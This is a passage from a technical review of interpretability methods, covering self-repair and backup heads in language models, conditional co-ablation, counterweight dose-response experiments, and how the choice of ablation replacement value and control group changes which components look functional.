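Wang and colleagues' backup heads were an early case of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* described the same pattern in whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. Later layers compensated for the loss of an attention layer, so direct effects matched total effects much less closely than expected.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair across many later layers of several models, in amounts that varied from head to head. They concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause. Part of it came from a few neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed.

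Another part of the self-repair came from the normalisation before the logits. Suppose the final stream is (8, 6) and one head wrote 2 of the 8. Let the margin be ten times the first entry, divided by the stream's length. The length is 10, so the margin is 8. Removing the head leaves (6, 6), which has a length of 8.5 and a margin of 7.1. The margin would have fallen to 6 if the length had stayed at 10, so the shorter stream restores 1.1 of the 2 lost logits, although no other component has changed its output. *GIM* removes this effect from gradient scores by holding the normalisation fixed on the backward pass, and adjusts the softmax's temperature to deal with repair inside attention.

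### Two heads, either of which is enough

Let a and b be the activity of two heads, each 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is missing, and let the behaviour metric be

M = a + b − ab

Suppose a and b are 1 when their respective heads are present and 0 when they are removed, and the metric is a + b − ab. The metric is 1 if either head is present and 0 only if both are missing, so removing only one has no effect. With both heads present, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, and likewise for b, so the gradient norm, gradient times activation and attribution patching all give both heads a score of zero.

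The interaction term is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects leave out:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing a − effect of removing b

Here it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, the whole effect. Expanding M around the intact state shows why the usual scores miss it. For changes δ_a and δ_b,

M = 1 + 0 × δ_a + 0 × δ_b − δ_a δ_b

Removing both heads makes each change −1, and the last term lowers M from 1 to 0. If a method changes only one head at a time, the other head's change is zero, so the last term is zero too. The second-order correction for attribution patching doesn't help, because it uses each component's own curvature and M is linear in a when the other head is fixed. Integrated gradients on one head also fails, because M stays at 1 along the whole path.

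Moving both heads together reveals the effect. Along the path from (1, 1) to (0, 0), each head's gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so each head is credited with half of the total effect. EAP-IG can therefore detect redundancy if blending the inputs weakens both heads at once.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that better use of the same measurements would not solve the problem. The proof adds a third head, n, to the formula above. This head is active, but nothing reads its output. On the intact model, b and n have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect. Once a is gone, removing b has an effect of 1 and removing n has no effect. A score that depends only on those three measurements must therefore rank b, a vital backup, and n, an inert head, equally. The proof does not cover measurements that compare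 components with each other, such as whether two heads are active on the same inputs.

### Conditional co-ablation

The same example suggests a test: remove a first, then see whether b has become more important. Gong and colleagues call this conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. It starts from a primary set S, the components a researcher already believes carry the behaviour, and ranks the remaining candidates as follows:

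1. Run the intact model and save its logits and probabilities.
2. Zero each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Zero the whole primary set together and save the new logits.
4. Zero the primary set plus each candidate, and measure the further change from step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

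The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities:

E(v) = sum over tokens i of p_i (v_i − v̄)²

where v_i is the change in token i's logit, p_i is the token's intact probability and v̄ is the weighted average change. Subtracting the average discards shifts that raise every logit equally, which the softmax ignores. The score for candidate u is then

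growth = E(effect of removing u when S is already gone) − E(effect of removing u alone)

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and removing b after a lowers the first token's logit by 1. The average drop is 0.8, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Removing b alone changes nothing, so b's growth is 0.16 − 0 = 0.16. The inert head n scores 0.

With three primary components, a candidate has seven possible interaction terms, one for each component, one for each pair and one for all three together. The method measures their sum, which is exactly the change in the candidate's effect between steps 2 and 4. For the IOI circuit, with three name movers as the primary set and 141 other heads as candidates, this takes 283 forward passes per prompt in addition to the intact run.

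### Finding the backup heads in the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backup heads above the other 133 candidates. In the first version of their paper, the ROC AUC was 0.33 for single ablation, 0.82 for the best gradient score (AtP* with GradDrop), and 0.91 for CoAx. In the revised version, the three figures are 0.60, 0.67 and 0.94. The order is the same, but the baselines changed so much that the exact size of CoAx's lead deserves little weight.

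The revised version also separates the effect of measuring after the name movers are removed from the effect of subtracting the intact model's values, either of which could explain the improvement. The table gives the ROC AUC for the backup heads.

| Score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Gradient times activation | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
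| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Subtracting each head's score before the removal from its score afterward matters more than the choice of score. A head that is important in both states ranks high after the removal even if it isn't a backup, and the subtraction takes out the importance it already had. Gradients do nearly as well as ablations when taken in both states, so first-order scores fail on backups mostly because of where researchers take the gradient. Gradient times activation needs only two forward and two backward passes per prompt for this comparison.

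Four of CoAx's top eight heads are documented backups, and its top 20 includes six of the eight documented backups. AtP* puts none in its top eight. Several checks support CoAx's ranking. All the backups are in the last three layers, but CoAx still scores 0.91 when the ranking is limited to heads in those layers. It scores 0.43 when random heads that do as much damage are removed instead of the name movers, so the result depends on removing the right components. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by knocking out the name movers, which makes the labels somewhat circular as a test of CoAx. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of five dormant heads from attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. CoAx scores 0.98 on this set, and single ablation scores 0.44.

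Methods other than CoAx can also find these heads. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers scores 0.93 without any ablation. CoAx also needs the primary set in advance. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowers its score to 0.74, and in the first version its score peaked at 0.60 when it had to find the primary set itself.

The joint ablations show how much the backups hide. The intact margin was 2.57 logits.

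| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither the documented name movers nor the backups seem to matter much alone, but removing both cuts the margin in half. Since half of the margin remains, these components don't fully explain it.

To test whether particular heads carry the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze other heads at their intact outputs. Freezing the documented backups caused a further loss of 0.57 logits, and freezing CoAx's top eight heads caused a further loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. But freezing AtP*'s top eight caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup. The size of the loss therefore shows that a set of heads matters after the removal, but not that those heads are the backups.

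### Transfer to induction in eight models

Researchers have not documented backup heads in any other model, so for induction Gong and colleagues measured damage instead. In each of eight models, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, used each method to choose ten more heads, and removed all 14. The table gives the resulting fall in the log-probability of the repeated tokens, divided by the fall when the ten extra heads were chosen at random. "Next induction heads" are the ten that rank just below the primary set by attention pattern.

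| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | AtP* | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

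Both CoAx and AtP* beat random heads in all eight models. Gong and colleagues' average, which weights model families equally, is slightly higher for AtP* (6.86 against 6.70), so CoAx's large advantage on the IOI backups does not carry over to this test. It is also a weak test for backups, because the IOI results had already shown that ablating a set of heads can do great damage even when the set is not the backup set.

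A more direct test compared CoAx scores with each head's share of the repair, which Gong and colleagues measured by removing a primary set of heads and then freezing heads one at a time. Across 12 combinations of mechanism and prompt form in GPT-2 small, the Spearman correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. The evidence for CoAx is strong on one circuit and modest elsewhere.

### Compensation that was already there

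The toy model in *The Hydra Effect* allowed for both backups and components that always cancel an earlier one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most compensation comes from "counterweights", components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact model and stop opposing it when it is deleted.

A single before-and-after ablation comparison cannot show whether a component switches on or always responds in proportion to the intervention's strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore varied that strength. They asked four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured behaviour as the average logit of the right answer's word forms minus that of the wrong answer's.

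In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect. For a core neuron with value a on a prompt and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. A dose λ sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it carries no information about which statement is true, and −1 gives it the partner's value. The experiment then nests a second intervention inside the first:

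1. Set the core to dose λ on the prompt and record the margin.
2. Set the core to dose λ on the partner prompt and record the value of a later component r, such as a neuron.
3. Repeat step 1 with r set to the value from step 2, and record the margin again.
4. Subtract the second margin from the first. The result, E_r(λ), is r's contribution at that dose.

Both margins come from runs with the same dose, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the core's own loss and leaves r's contribution. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it.

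For doses between −1 and +1, the contributions fell close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is r's contribution at the midpoint and γ_r is its coupling to the core. If γ_r is negative, r is a counterweight, and if it is positive, r is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. If own_r = −0.2 and γ_r = −1, r contributes −1.2 in the intact model, −0.2 at the midpoint and +0.8 at the partner's value. Ablating the core to its midpoint therefore raises r's contribution by 1.0, which a researcher would record as self-repair even though r follows the same rule throughout.

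Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu fitted the line at three doses for 81 later directions (neurons and similar units) whose weights write words such as "true" or "wrong". The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of these were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at two new doses, +½ and −½, with a typical error of 9 percent of the direction's range. In Gemma, one neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 at an extreme dose. The normalisation effect explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. Gong and colleagues likewise found that about 80 percent of the growth in the IOI backups remained when they froze the normalisation.

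The size of the coupling also correlated with how well a direction's input weights line up with the core's output (0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). The weights therefore help predict which components will respond, but not whether they will oppose the core or relay it.

The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so the test is stronger evidence that the response is smooth than that it is linear. The sample is also limited, because every direction in it promotes truth-related words and the task is to give a single True/False answer.

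### Counterweights and backups in the IOI circuit

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit allows a comparison of the two accounts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and measured ten circuit heads in the two layers after them. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for the negative name mover 10.7, and the next steepest was −0.13. Earlier work had shown that head 10.7 suppresses whichever word the model is about to predict. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", this head has less to suppress, as the counterweight account predicts. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response that became straight once the experimenters also controlled 10.7.

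The fit is poorer for the backup heads. Two documented backups, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes indistinguishable from zero. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, however, head 10.6's direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 logits when they removed the name movers. They also removed name mover 10.0, but that cannot explain the disagreement, because 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.6 and cannot influence it. The disagreement probably comes from the replacement value or the readout. The IOI fits are also somewhat fragile. Leaving out the intact dose made two of the heads that the core can reach fail the test and one head that it cannot reach pass.

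A negative slope does not prove that a head opposes the answer in the intact model. If own_r = 0.1 and γ_r = −0.1, the head contributes 0 in the intact model and 0.1 when the core is neutral. This could be described as opposition that exactly cancels the head's own support or, more simply, as an inactive backup that turns on gradually. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in four steps, the backups' contribution grew at each step. The straight line therefore counts against a sudden switch but does not rule out backups.

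Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that both processes occur, in roughly equal amounts. Removing the name movers took away 2.52 logits of direct contribution. The combined contribution of the eight backups rose from +0.57 to +1.68, a gain of 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17, so together they no longer opposed the answer.

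CoAx is designed to find only the first kind, because it looks for heads whose effect grows. A head whose opposition shrinks towards zero gets a negative score. Unlike a backup that responds only to a large change, a counterweight that always responds in proportion affects the intact model's gradients. Attribution patching should therefore estimate the core's total effect fairly well in that case.

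### Zero, mean and resample ablation as doses

Every replacement value v for the core corresponds to some dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation puts the neuron 2 below the midpoint on both statements. On the true statement this is a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its value for the false one. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which doubles the neuron's normal signal. Zeroing the neuron therefore damages the right answer on the true statement and may strengthen it on the false one.

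Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 here if the average over the data is 2. On another pair, where the neuron outputs 2.3 and 2.1, the same average gives the true statement a dose of −2, because the small gap between the two values magnifies the average's distance from their midpoint. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the randomly drawn prompt. It is near +1 if the prompt is of the same kind, which changes little, and near −1 if it is of the opposite kind.

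In the IOI circuit, the average dose from mean ablation was neutral for both name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1, in which the straight-line rule holds, for 40 percent of prompt pairs with head 9.6 and 8 percent with head 9.9. Two studies that give the same head different doses can therefore report different amounts of self-repair. Researchers comparing heads should choose the dose, or at least report it.

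### When patching and ablation must disagree

Replacement values can also make patching and ablation disagree in a model with no repair at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies a simplified network in which several components, called carriers, each add a number to a decision score. A positive score means answer A and a negative score means answer B. Let α be a carrier's activation and β the weight with which it affects the score. For an input that should get answer B,

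patching in the carrier's value from an A input changes the score by β(α_A − α_B)

ablating the carrier changes the score by −βα_B

The change from patching depends on the difference in the carrier's level between the two inputs, and the change from ablation depends on its level on one of them. The changes are equal only if the carrier is inactive on the A input (α_A = 0). Otherwise, either can be larger. The two tests give opposite results when only one change is large enough to push the score past zero.

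Khemais constructed a case in which every patch flips the answer but no single ablation does. It has three carriers, each with β = 1, α_A = 1 and α_B = −0.5, and a constant of 0.5 added to the score.

| Intervention on the B input | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | B |
| Patch any one carrier | +0.5 | A |
| Ablate any one carrier | −0.5 | B |
| Ablate all three | +0.5 | A |

The carriers' effects only add up, so the middle rows don't show self-repair, though a researcher might read them that way. On the dose scale, the patch is a dose of −1 and the ablation a dose of +⅓, so the ablation is the weaker intervention. Measuring the score instead of the answer would show that each ablation lowers the score a third as much as the patch does. In the earlier example with M = a + b − ab, by contrast, the score stays at 1 until both heads are removed.

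Khemais ablates carriers by editing the model's weights. For a single component, this gives the same result as making the matching edit to its output during a run, so the disagreement comes from the replacement value, not from editing weights instead of activations.

The theory also predicts that a successful joint ablation of a set of carriers gives both inputs the average of their two original scores, if the removed contributions sum to zero over the pair and nothing else distinguishes the inputs. The model then gives both the same answer, so it is right on one and wrong on the other, and the sign of the average determines which. For example, scores of +3.5 and −1 would average +1.25, and the model would answer A to both.

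Khemais tested these predictions on small transformers trained to look up values by key in one of two formats. In one network, patching a single MLP layer flipped 85 percent of answers, but ablating it left 57 percent of answers correct. In another, ablating one head made the model misread one format 93 percent of the time, and ablating that head together with its layer's MLP made it misread the other format 98 percent of the time. The simple theory rules out this reversal if both ablations meet its conditions, so at least one did not. The conditions held closely enough to guarantee a collapse for only 10 percent of the pairs tested, although both inputs ended up on the predicted side in 44.5 percent.

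These departures probably occur because components interact, since removing a head also changes the output of its layer's MLP. Across 39 ablations, the larger this interaction, the less often the simple theory predicted the edited network's answers (Spearman correlation −0.83). Khemais had seen a clean cut-off between success and failure in the first 14 ablations, but it did not hold across all 39.

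*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a companion paper, splits the interaction into a part within each layer and a part between layers. Over 1,440 measurements on the same networks, the typical size was 0.31 logits within layers and 0.59 between layers. The two parts often cancel, so their sum was typically only 0.30. Correcting a prediction only for interactions within each layer would therefore leave an error of 0.59 logits, about twice the 0.30 error with no correction.

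## How replacement values and control groups change the verdict

Whether a component looks functional or inert under ablation depends on the value that replaces its output and the control that researchers compare the damage with. Changing either one can reverse the result for the same behaviour.

### What a replacement value removes and adds

Training adjusts later layers to the values that a component normally produces. If one entry of a head's output always lies between 2 and 4, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input they were never trained on, and their response may have little to do with the information the head carries. Models trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the network, are an exception because they learn to treat zero as a missing signal. Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages components to duplicate each other's functions, which makes behaviours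 harder to locate.

Replacing a component's output with its mean over a reference set keeps whatever all the inputs in that set have in common, but the mean can be a value the component never produces. For example, if a component outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, its mean is 0. A resampled value is always one the component produces, but it carries information about a different input.

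Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the current input, and spoofing, which is the harm from false information in the replacement value. Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers with 99 percent confidence, relying entirely on one component. If a neutral replacement value makes the model give each answer 50 percent probability, the KL divergence from its original prediction is 0.64. If the value comes from an input with the opposite answer, the model becomes 99 percent sure of the wrong answer, and the divergence is 4.5. Resample ablation draws such an input half the time, so the average divergence is about 2.25, of which only 0.64 reflects deletion.

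### How optimal ablation chooses its constant

Written as a formula, optimal ablation's constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction when the component outputs a, and L is the KL divergence between them. Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. If later layers responded linearly and L were a squared error, the mean would be the best constant.

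Replacing a component's output with the best constant does the least damage of any ablation method that ignores the current input. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, and resampling averages the damage over many, so none of them can do less. Li and Janson attribute any damage above this minimum to spoofing.

They tested the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They also ran counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names. This keeps most of the sentence intact, and they consider it the best earlier method for measuring the effect of deleting a component when such sentence pairs exist.

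| Replacement value | Damage to the median component, as a multiple of optimal ablation's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Resampled | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual | 1.1 | 1 |

These gaps are large enough to change a component's label. If ablating a head has an effect of 0.09 with zero, 0.03 with the mean and 0.01 with the optimal constant, then at a threshold of 0.02 the head counts as functional under the first two methods and inert under the third. The ranking of components also changes, most of all under zero ablation.

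The choice of replacement value also affects how good a published circuit looks. With optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit, the best circuit of the same size as Wang and colleagues' did 29 percent less damage than theirs. Under the other ablation methods, circuits with fewer connections than theirs did 84 to 85 percent less damage. The hand-built circuit therefore looks far from the best available under mean ablation but fairly close under optimal ablation.

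Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. If a component always sends later layers a strong and exact signal, there may be no neutral constant to replace it with, so some spoofing remains. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the fitted constant may activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task. They think this is unlikely in complex tasks because spare mechanisms waste capacity, but GPT-2 small has such mechanisms, the backup name movers, for the task they tested.

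### A head-to-feature link that disappeared

An independent researcher described a sharper disagreement on an online forum in 2026. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and picked out a feature that activates when a recent word or phrase recurs. They then ablated layer 12's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences in which a pair A B appears and A later returns, and measured how the feature's activation changed.

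| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 seems to drive the feature under zero ablation, but no head does under mean ablation. The researcher trusted the mean-ablation result because a head's output is never exactly zero in normal operation, and the model may react unpredictably when it is.

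A simpler explanation is that head 3 pushes the feature by about the same amount on every test sequence. If the feature's activation is 10 and the head always supplies 6 of it, zeroing the head leaves 4, while replacing its output with the mean leaves 10. Only layer 12's MLP and normalisation steps lie between the head and the point where the autoencoder reads the stream, so changing the head's output is unlikely to affect the feature unpredictably.

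A steady push from head 3 could be a constant offset that carries no information about the input, or it could signal that a token has repeated. Every test sequence contains a repeat, so a mean over those sequences may preserve the information that the ablation should remove. A mean over sequences without repeats would separate the two possibilities. Wang and colleagues took the same precaution on the IOI task. Without it, the mean-ablation result does not prove that head 3 is inert for this feature.

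The two methods sometimes agree, even in this experiment. Ablating head 6 lowered another feature, one for repeated phrasing, by about 30 percent under both methods.

### Why zero and mean ablation can also agree

Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation and got results close to those from zero ablation. In each of five models, they built a circuit for each of six tasks, then ablated each circuit and measured the fall in accuracy on every task, for 180 results in total. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the falls under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.97 under stricter rules for which components belong in a circuit.

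A strong correlation between zero-ablation and mean-ablation scores is compatible with the roughly threefold gap between the two methods in Li and Janson's results, because correlation ignores overall size. If zero ablation of three circuits lowers accuracy by 90, 60 and 30 points and mean ablation lowers it by 30, 20 and 10, the correlation is exactly 1, but a 25-point threshold counts all three circuits as functional under zero ablation and only one under mean ablation. In Li and Subramani's data, the sizes were also similar, with the necessity score for circuits found with EAP-IG averaging 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation.

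Much of the match is probably due to the size of these circuits. They contain tens of components, including many of the model's MLP layers, and removing that much breaks the model whatever the replacement. The forum case involved only one head and one feature. The reference sets also differed. Li and Subramani averaged over altered prompts with different answers, so their means were less likely to preserve the answer.

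Agreement was weaker for circuits of single neurons, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for two ways of choosing the neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, the necessity of one kind of neuron circuit was 0.48 under zero ablation and 0.39 under mean ablation. But the correlation was higher, between 0.91 and 0.98, for smaller sets of neurons that recur across most examples, so the number of ablated parts does not fully explain the differences in agreement.

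### Leakage in a model of the fly's visual system

Using a mean as the replacement value can leak enough information to make a useless circuit look complete. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) showed this in flyvis, a network that estimates motion in video and whose wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. Flyvis is not a transformer, but it is small enough to test exhaustively. Dhawan separately ablated each of its 604 types of connection between cell types, in ten trained copies of the network and for two behaviours.

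Dhawan replaced a connection's signal with zero, its average on the same clip, its average on clips moving in other directions (the held-out mean), or its signal during the other behaviour. Dhawan then listed the 20 most important connections under the zero, held-out mean and other-behaviour replacements. On average, only five to seven connections were on all three lists.

The same experiment tested gradient scores against a kind of ablation they weren't designed to predict. The attribution-patching score for zero ablation multiplies a connection's weight by its gradient. The mean-ablation version subtracts the effect of the signal that the mean puts back. The table gives averages over both behaviours, counting the 20 connections with the largest ablation effects as functional.

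| Gradient score estimates | Ablation measures | Spearman correlation | ROC AUC | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

Scores computed for the wrong replacement value still ranked most of the important connections near the top, so the mismatch barely affected the ROC AUC. But they were nearly useless for predicting the size of the effects, even among the strongest connections. A low correlation between gradients and ablation can therefore come from a mismatched replacement value, which is very easy to fix.

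Dhawan next asked whether the top-ranked connections could produce the behaviour on their own. A set passed if, with every other connection ablated, the network's estimates of direction and speed stayed close to the intact network's on at least six of eight clips. With the rest set to zero, the ten networks needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections, even when Dhawan ranked the connections by their true individual effects. When he ranked them by attribution patching, the networks needed all 604. A search that added connections one at a time found no passing set of 60 or fewer. Setting hundreds of connections to zero deprives the remaining cells of their usual input, so part of this failure may come from the replacement value.

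When Dhawan instead replaced the other connections with their averages on the same clip, the search found a passing set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of the 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the network's output, so the other 13 could not have carried visual information through the network. The answer came from the roughly 600 "removed" connections, because their average signals were taken from the intact network watching the same clip, and those averages differ with the direction of motion.

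Language-model experiments can leak in the same way. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own value. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

Dhawan also found that a one-sided test can pass broken circuits. Some sets of two to eight connections passed because they produced more than 80 percent of the original output on a single clip, but in some cases the output was over 1,000 times the original. The same sets reproduced the network's behaviour on at most two of the eight clips.

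### Necessity against specificity

Even with a sound replacement value, a large fall in accuracy shows only that a task needs the ablated components. Other tasks may need them just as much. Li and Subramani measure specificity by comparing the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the circuits of other tasks:

specificity gap = fall in accuracy on task A after ablating A's circuit − average fall on task A after ablating each other task's circuit

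If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 59 on average, the addition circuit is highly necessary, but its specificity gap is only 1 point.

The real results for heads and MLP layers were close to this. EAP-IG circuits had an average gap of 0.7 points, despite an average necessity of 0.56. A second scoring method, RelP, gave a gap of 5.4 points. For neuron circuits, the two methods gave gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. Mean ablation raised all four gaps by 0.9 to 6.7 points, but they remained much larger for neuron circuits.

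The coarse circuits are not specific to their tasks because they mostly contain the same components. Based on the average overlap, two EAP-IG circuits of equal size would share about 72 percent of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. One of the other three was a head that attends mainly to the start of the text. These components are functional for every task in the study, so they explain little about any one task.

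Removing only the components unique to a circuit usually hurt other tasks as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, losing 95 percent of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25 percent of theirs.

Neuron circuits had the opposite weakness of varying from one example to the next. With EAP-IG, the neurons common to at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9 percent of any one example's circuit, compared with 88.6 percent for heads and MLP layers. Ablating a fixed set of components can therefore have little effect even when each example depends on components of its own. On the IOI task in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy stayed at 100 percent after ablation of the 256 learned features that recurred across sentences. Ablating each sentence's own top-scoring features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude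 that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between sentences. The second ablation also removed at least four times as many features, so the comparison is unequal.

### Designing a matched random control

A random control should use components from outside the tested set that match it in number, type and layer. Layers matter because the harm from a random removal can depend heavily on which layers lose components. Eswar and colleagues found that removing random rows did far less harm when each layer lost only as many rows as integrated gradients had marked safe to remove there than when the rows came from anywhere in the model.

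Li and Subramani matched control components to the circuit by number and type but not by layer. In Gemma-2-2B, they could not have matched even number and type for every task, because the addition circuit contains most of the model's 26 MLP layers and leaves at most a handful for the control. For circuits this large, comparing with another task's circuit is more informative than comparing with random components.

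Many random sets are needed because ablating any one of them may happen to do unusually large or small damage. If a tested set is no different from random ones, its chance of doing more damage than all N random sets is 1/(N + 1), which is 20 percent for four sets, about 5 percent for 20 and 1 percent for 99. Small models limit the number of possible sets. For three heads in a 12-head layer, 84 control sets can be drawn from the other nine heads, but for two heads in one of Ye's four-head layers, the only control set is the other two heads.

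Random controls can also be too easy to beat. Dhawan kept only the 32 cell types that anatomists associate with motion detection and tested whether the fly network's motion-sensitive cells still responded to the right directions. Each control kept the same 21 core types and replaced the other 11 with random ones. The anatomical set beat all 20 of its controls in 35 of 50 trained networks, when about two would be expected by chance. But 989 of the 1,000 random sets scored zero, so almost any sign of direction sensitivity was enough to beat them. The anatomical set met Dhawan's criterion for preserving the cells' tuning in only four networks.

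### Calibrating where nothing is decided

Ablating random heads tests whether ablating a chosen group does unusual damage. Another control ablates the same heads at a different point. *Characterize Then Distill* uses this control on Qwen3-14B, a language model that reads a patient's discharge summary and writes diagnosis codes one character at a time. The code's first letter gives the broad area of medicine. A head's importance is how much mean-ablating it reduces the model's preference for the character the model wrote over the alternatives.

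As a control, the study repeated the measurement at points in the model's ordinary prose, using a random letter in place of the decision. This gave the earlier counts of 309 positive and 282 negative heads, together 37 percent of the model's 1,600. The statistical procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 percent, so it would usually have found no heads if ablation had no effect at these points. The effects are therefore real, but they are unrelated to choosing a diagnosis. Removing a head shifts many logits at once, and a test for any nonzero effect detects these general shifts.

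The corrected ranking subtracts it:

corrected importance = importance at decisions − importance at points without a decision

Subtracting a head's score elsewhere from its score at decisions can change which head ranks higher. A head that scores 0.30 at decisions and 0.28 elsewhere falls to 0.02, below a head that scores 0.12 and 0.01, which falls only to 0.11. When the study compared one half of the decision-free points with the other half, the corrected procedure made no discoveries.

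The table shows the effect of ablating heads from the top and bottom of the corrected ranking for the first letter, measured as the share of the model's preference that the ablation removed. A value above 1 means that the model favoured another letter after the ablation. The last column shows how much of the original choice returned when the outputs of 100 heads were copied into a run on another patient's summary.

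| Heads | 8 ablated | 40 ablated | 100 ablated | 100 copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of corrected ranking | 0.62 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Bottom of corrected ranking | −0.36 | 0.89 | 1.57 | −0.33 |

Ablating the bottom 100 heads did almost as much damage as ablating the top 100. The subtraction pushes heads with large general effects to the bottom, and removing enough of them disrupts the decision along with the model's other behavior. With only a random control, both groups would have looked functional. Copying each group's outputs into a run on another patient's summary distinguished them, because only the top heads carried over the original choice.

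The correction depends on how well the decision-free points serve as controls for the decisions. Those points are in prose and the decisions are inside codes, so a head that helps write any code would keep a high corrected score even if it did not help choose the right one. In the study, the same head ranked first for all three kinds of decision, which could mean either that it takes part in every choice or that it supports writing codes in general. Comparing a head's importance at one kind of decision with its importance at the others would test specificity more strictly.

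## Evidence on functional and inert components in trained models

Besides gradients, easily measured signs that a component matters include a recognisable attention pattern in a head, a probe's ability to decode the right answer from a feature, and an unusually large weight. Several studies from 2026 checked such signs against interventions in trained models, with mixed results.

### Finding induction heads by their attention pattern

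Xu proposed a three-step recipe for finding the heads behind a task:

1. Rank all heads by how varied their outputs are over the course of training.
2. Screen every head for the attention pattern that the task requires.
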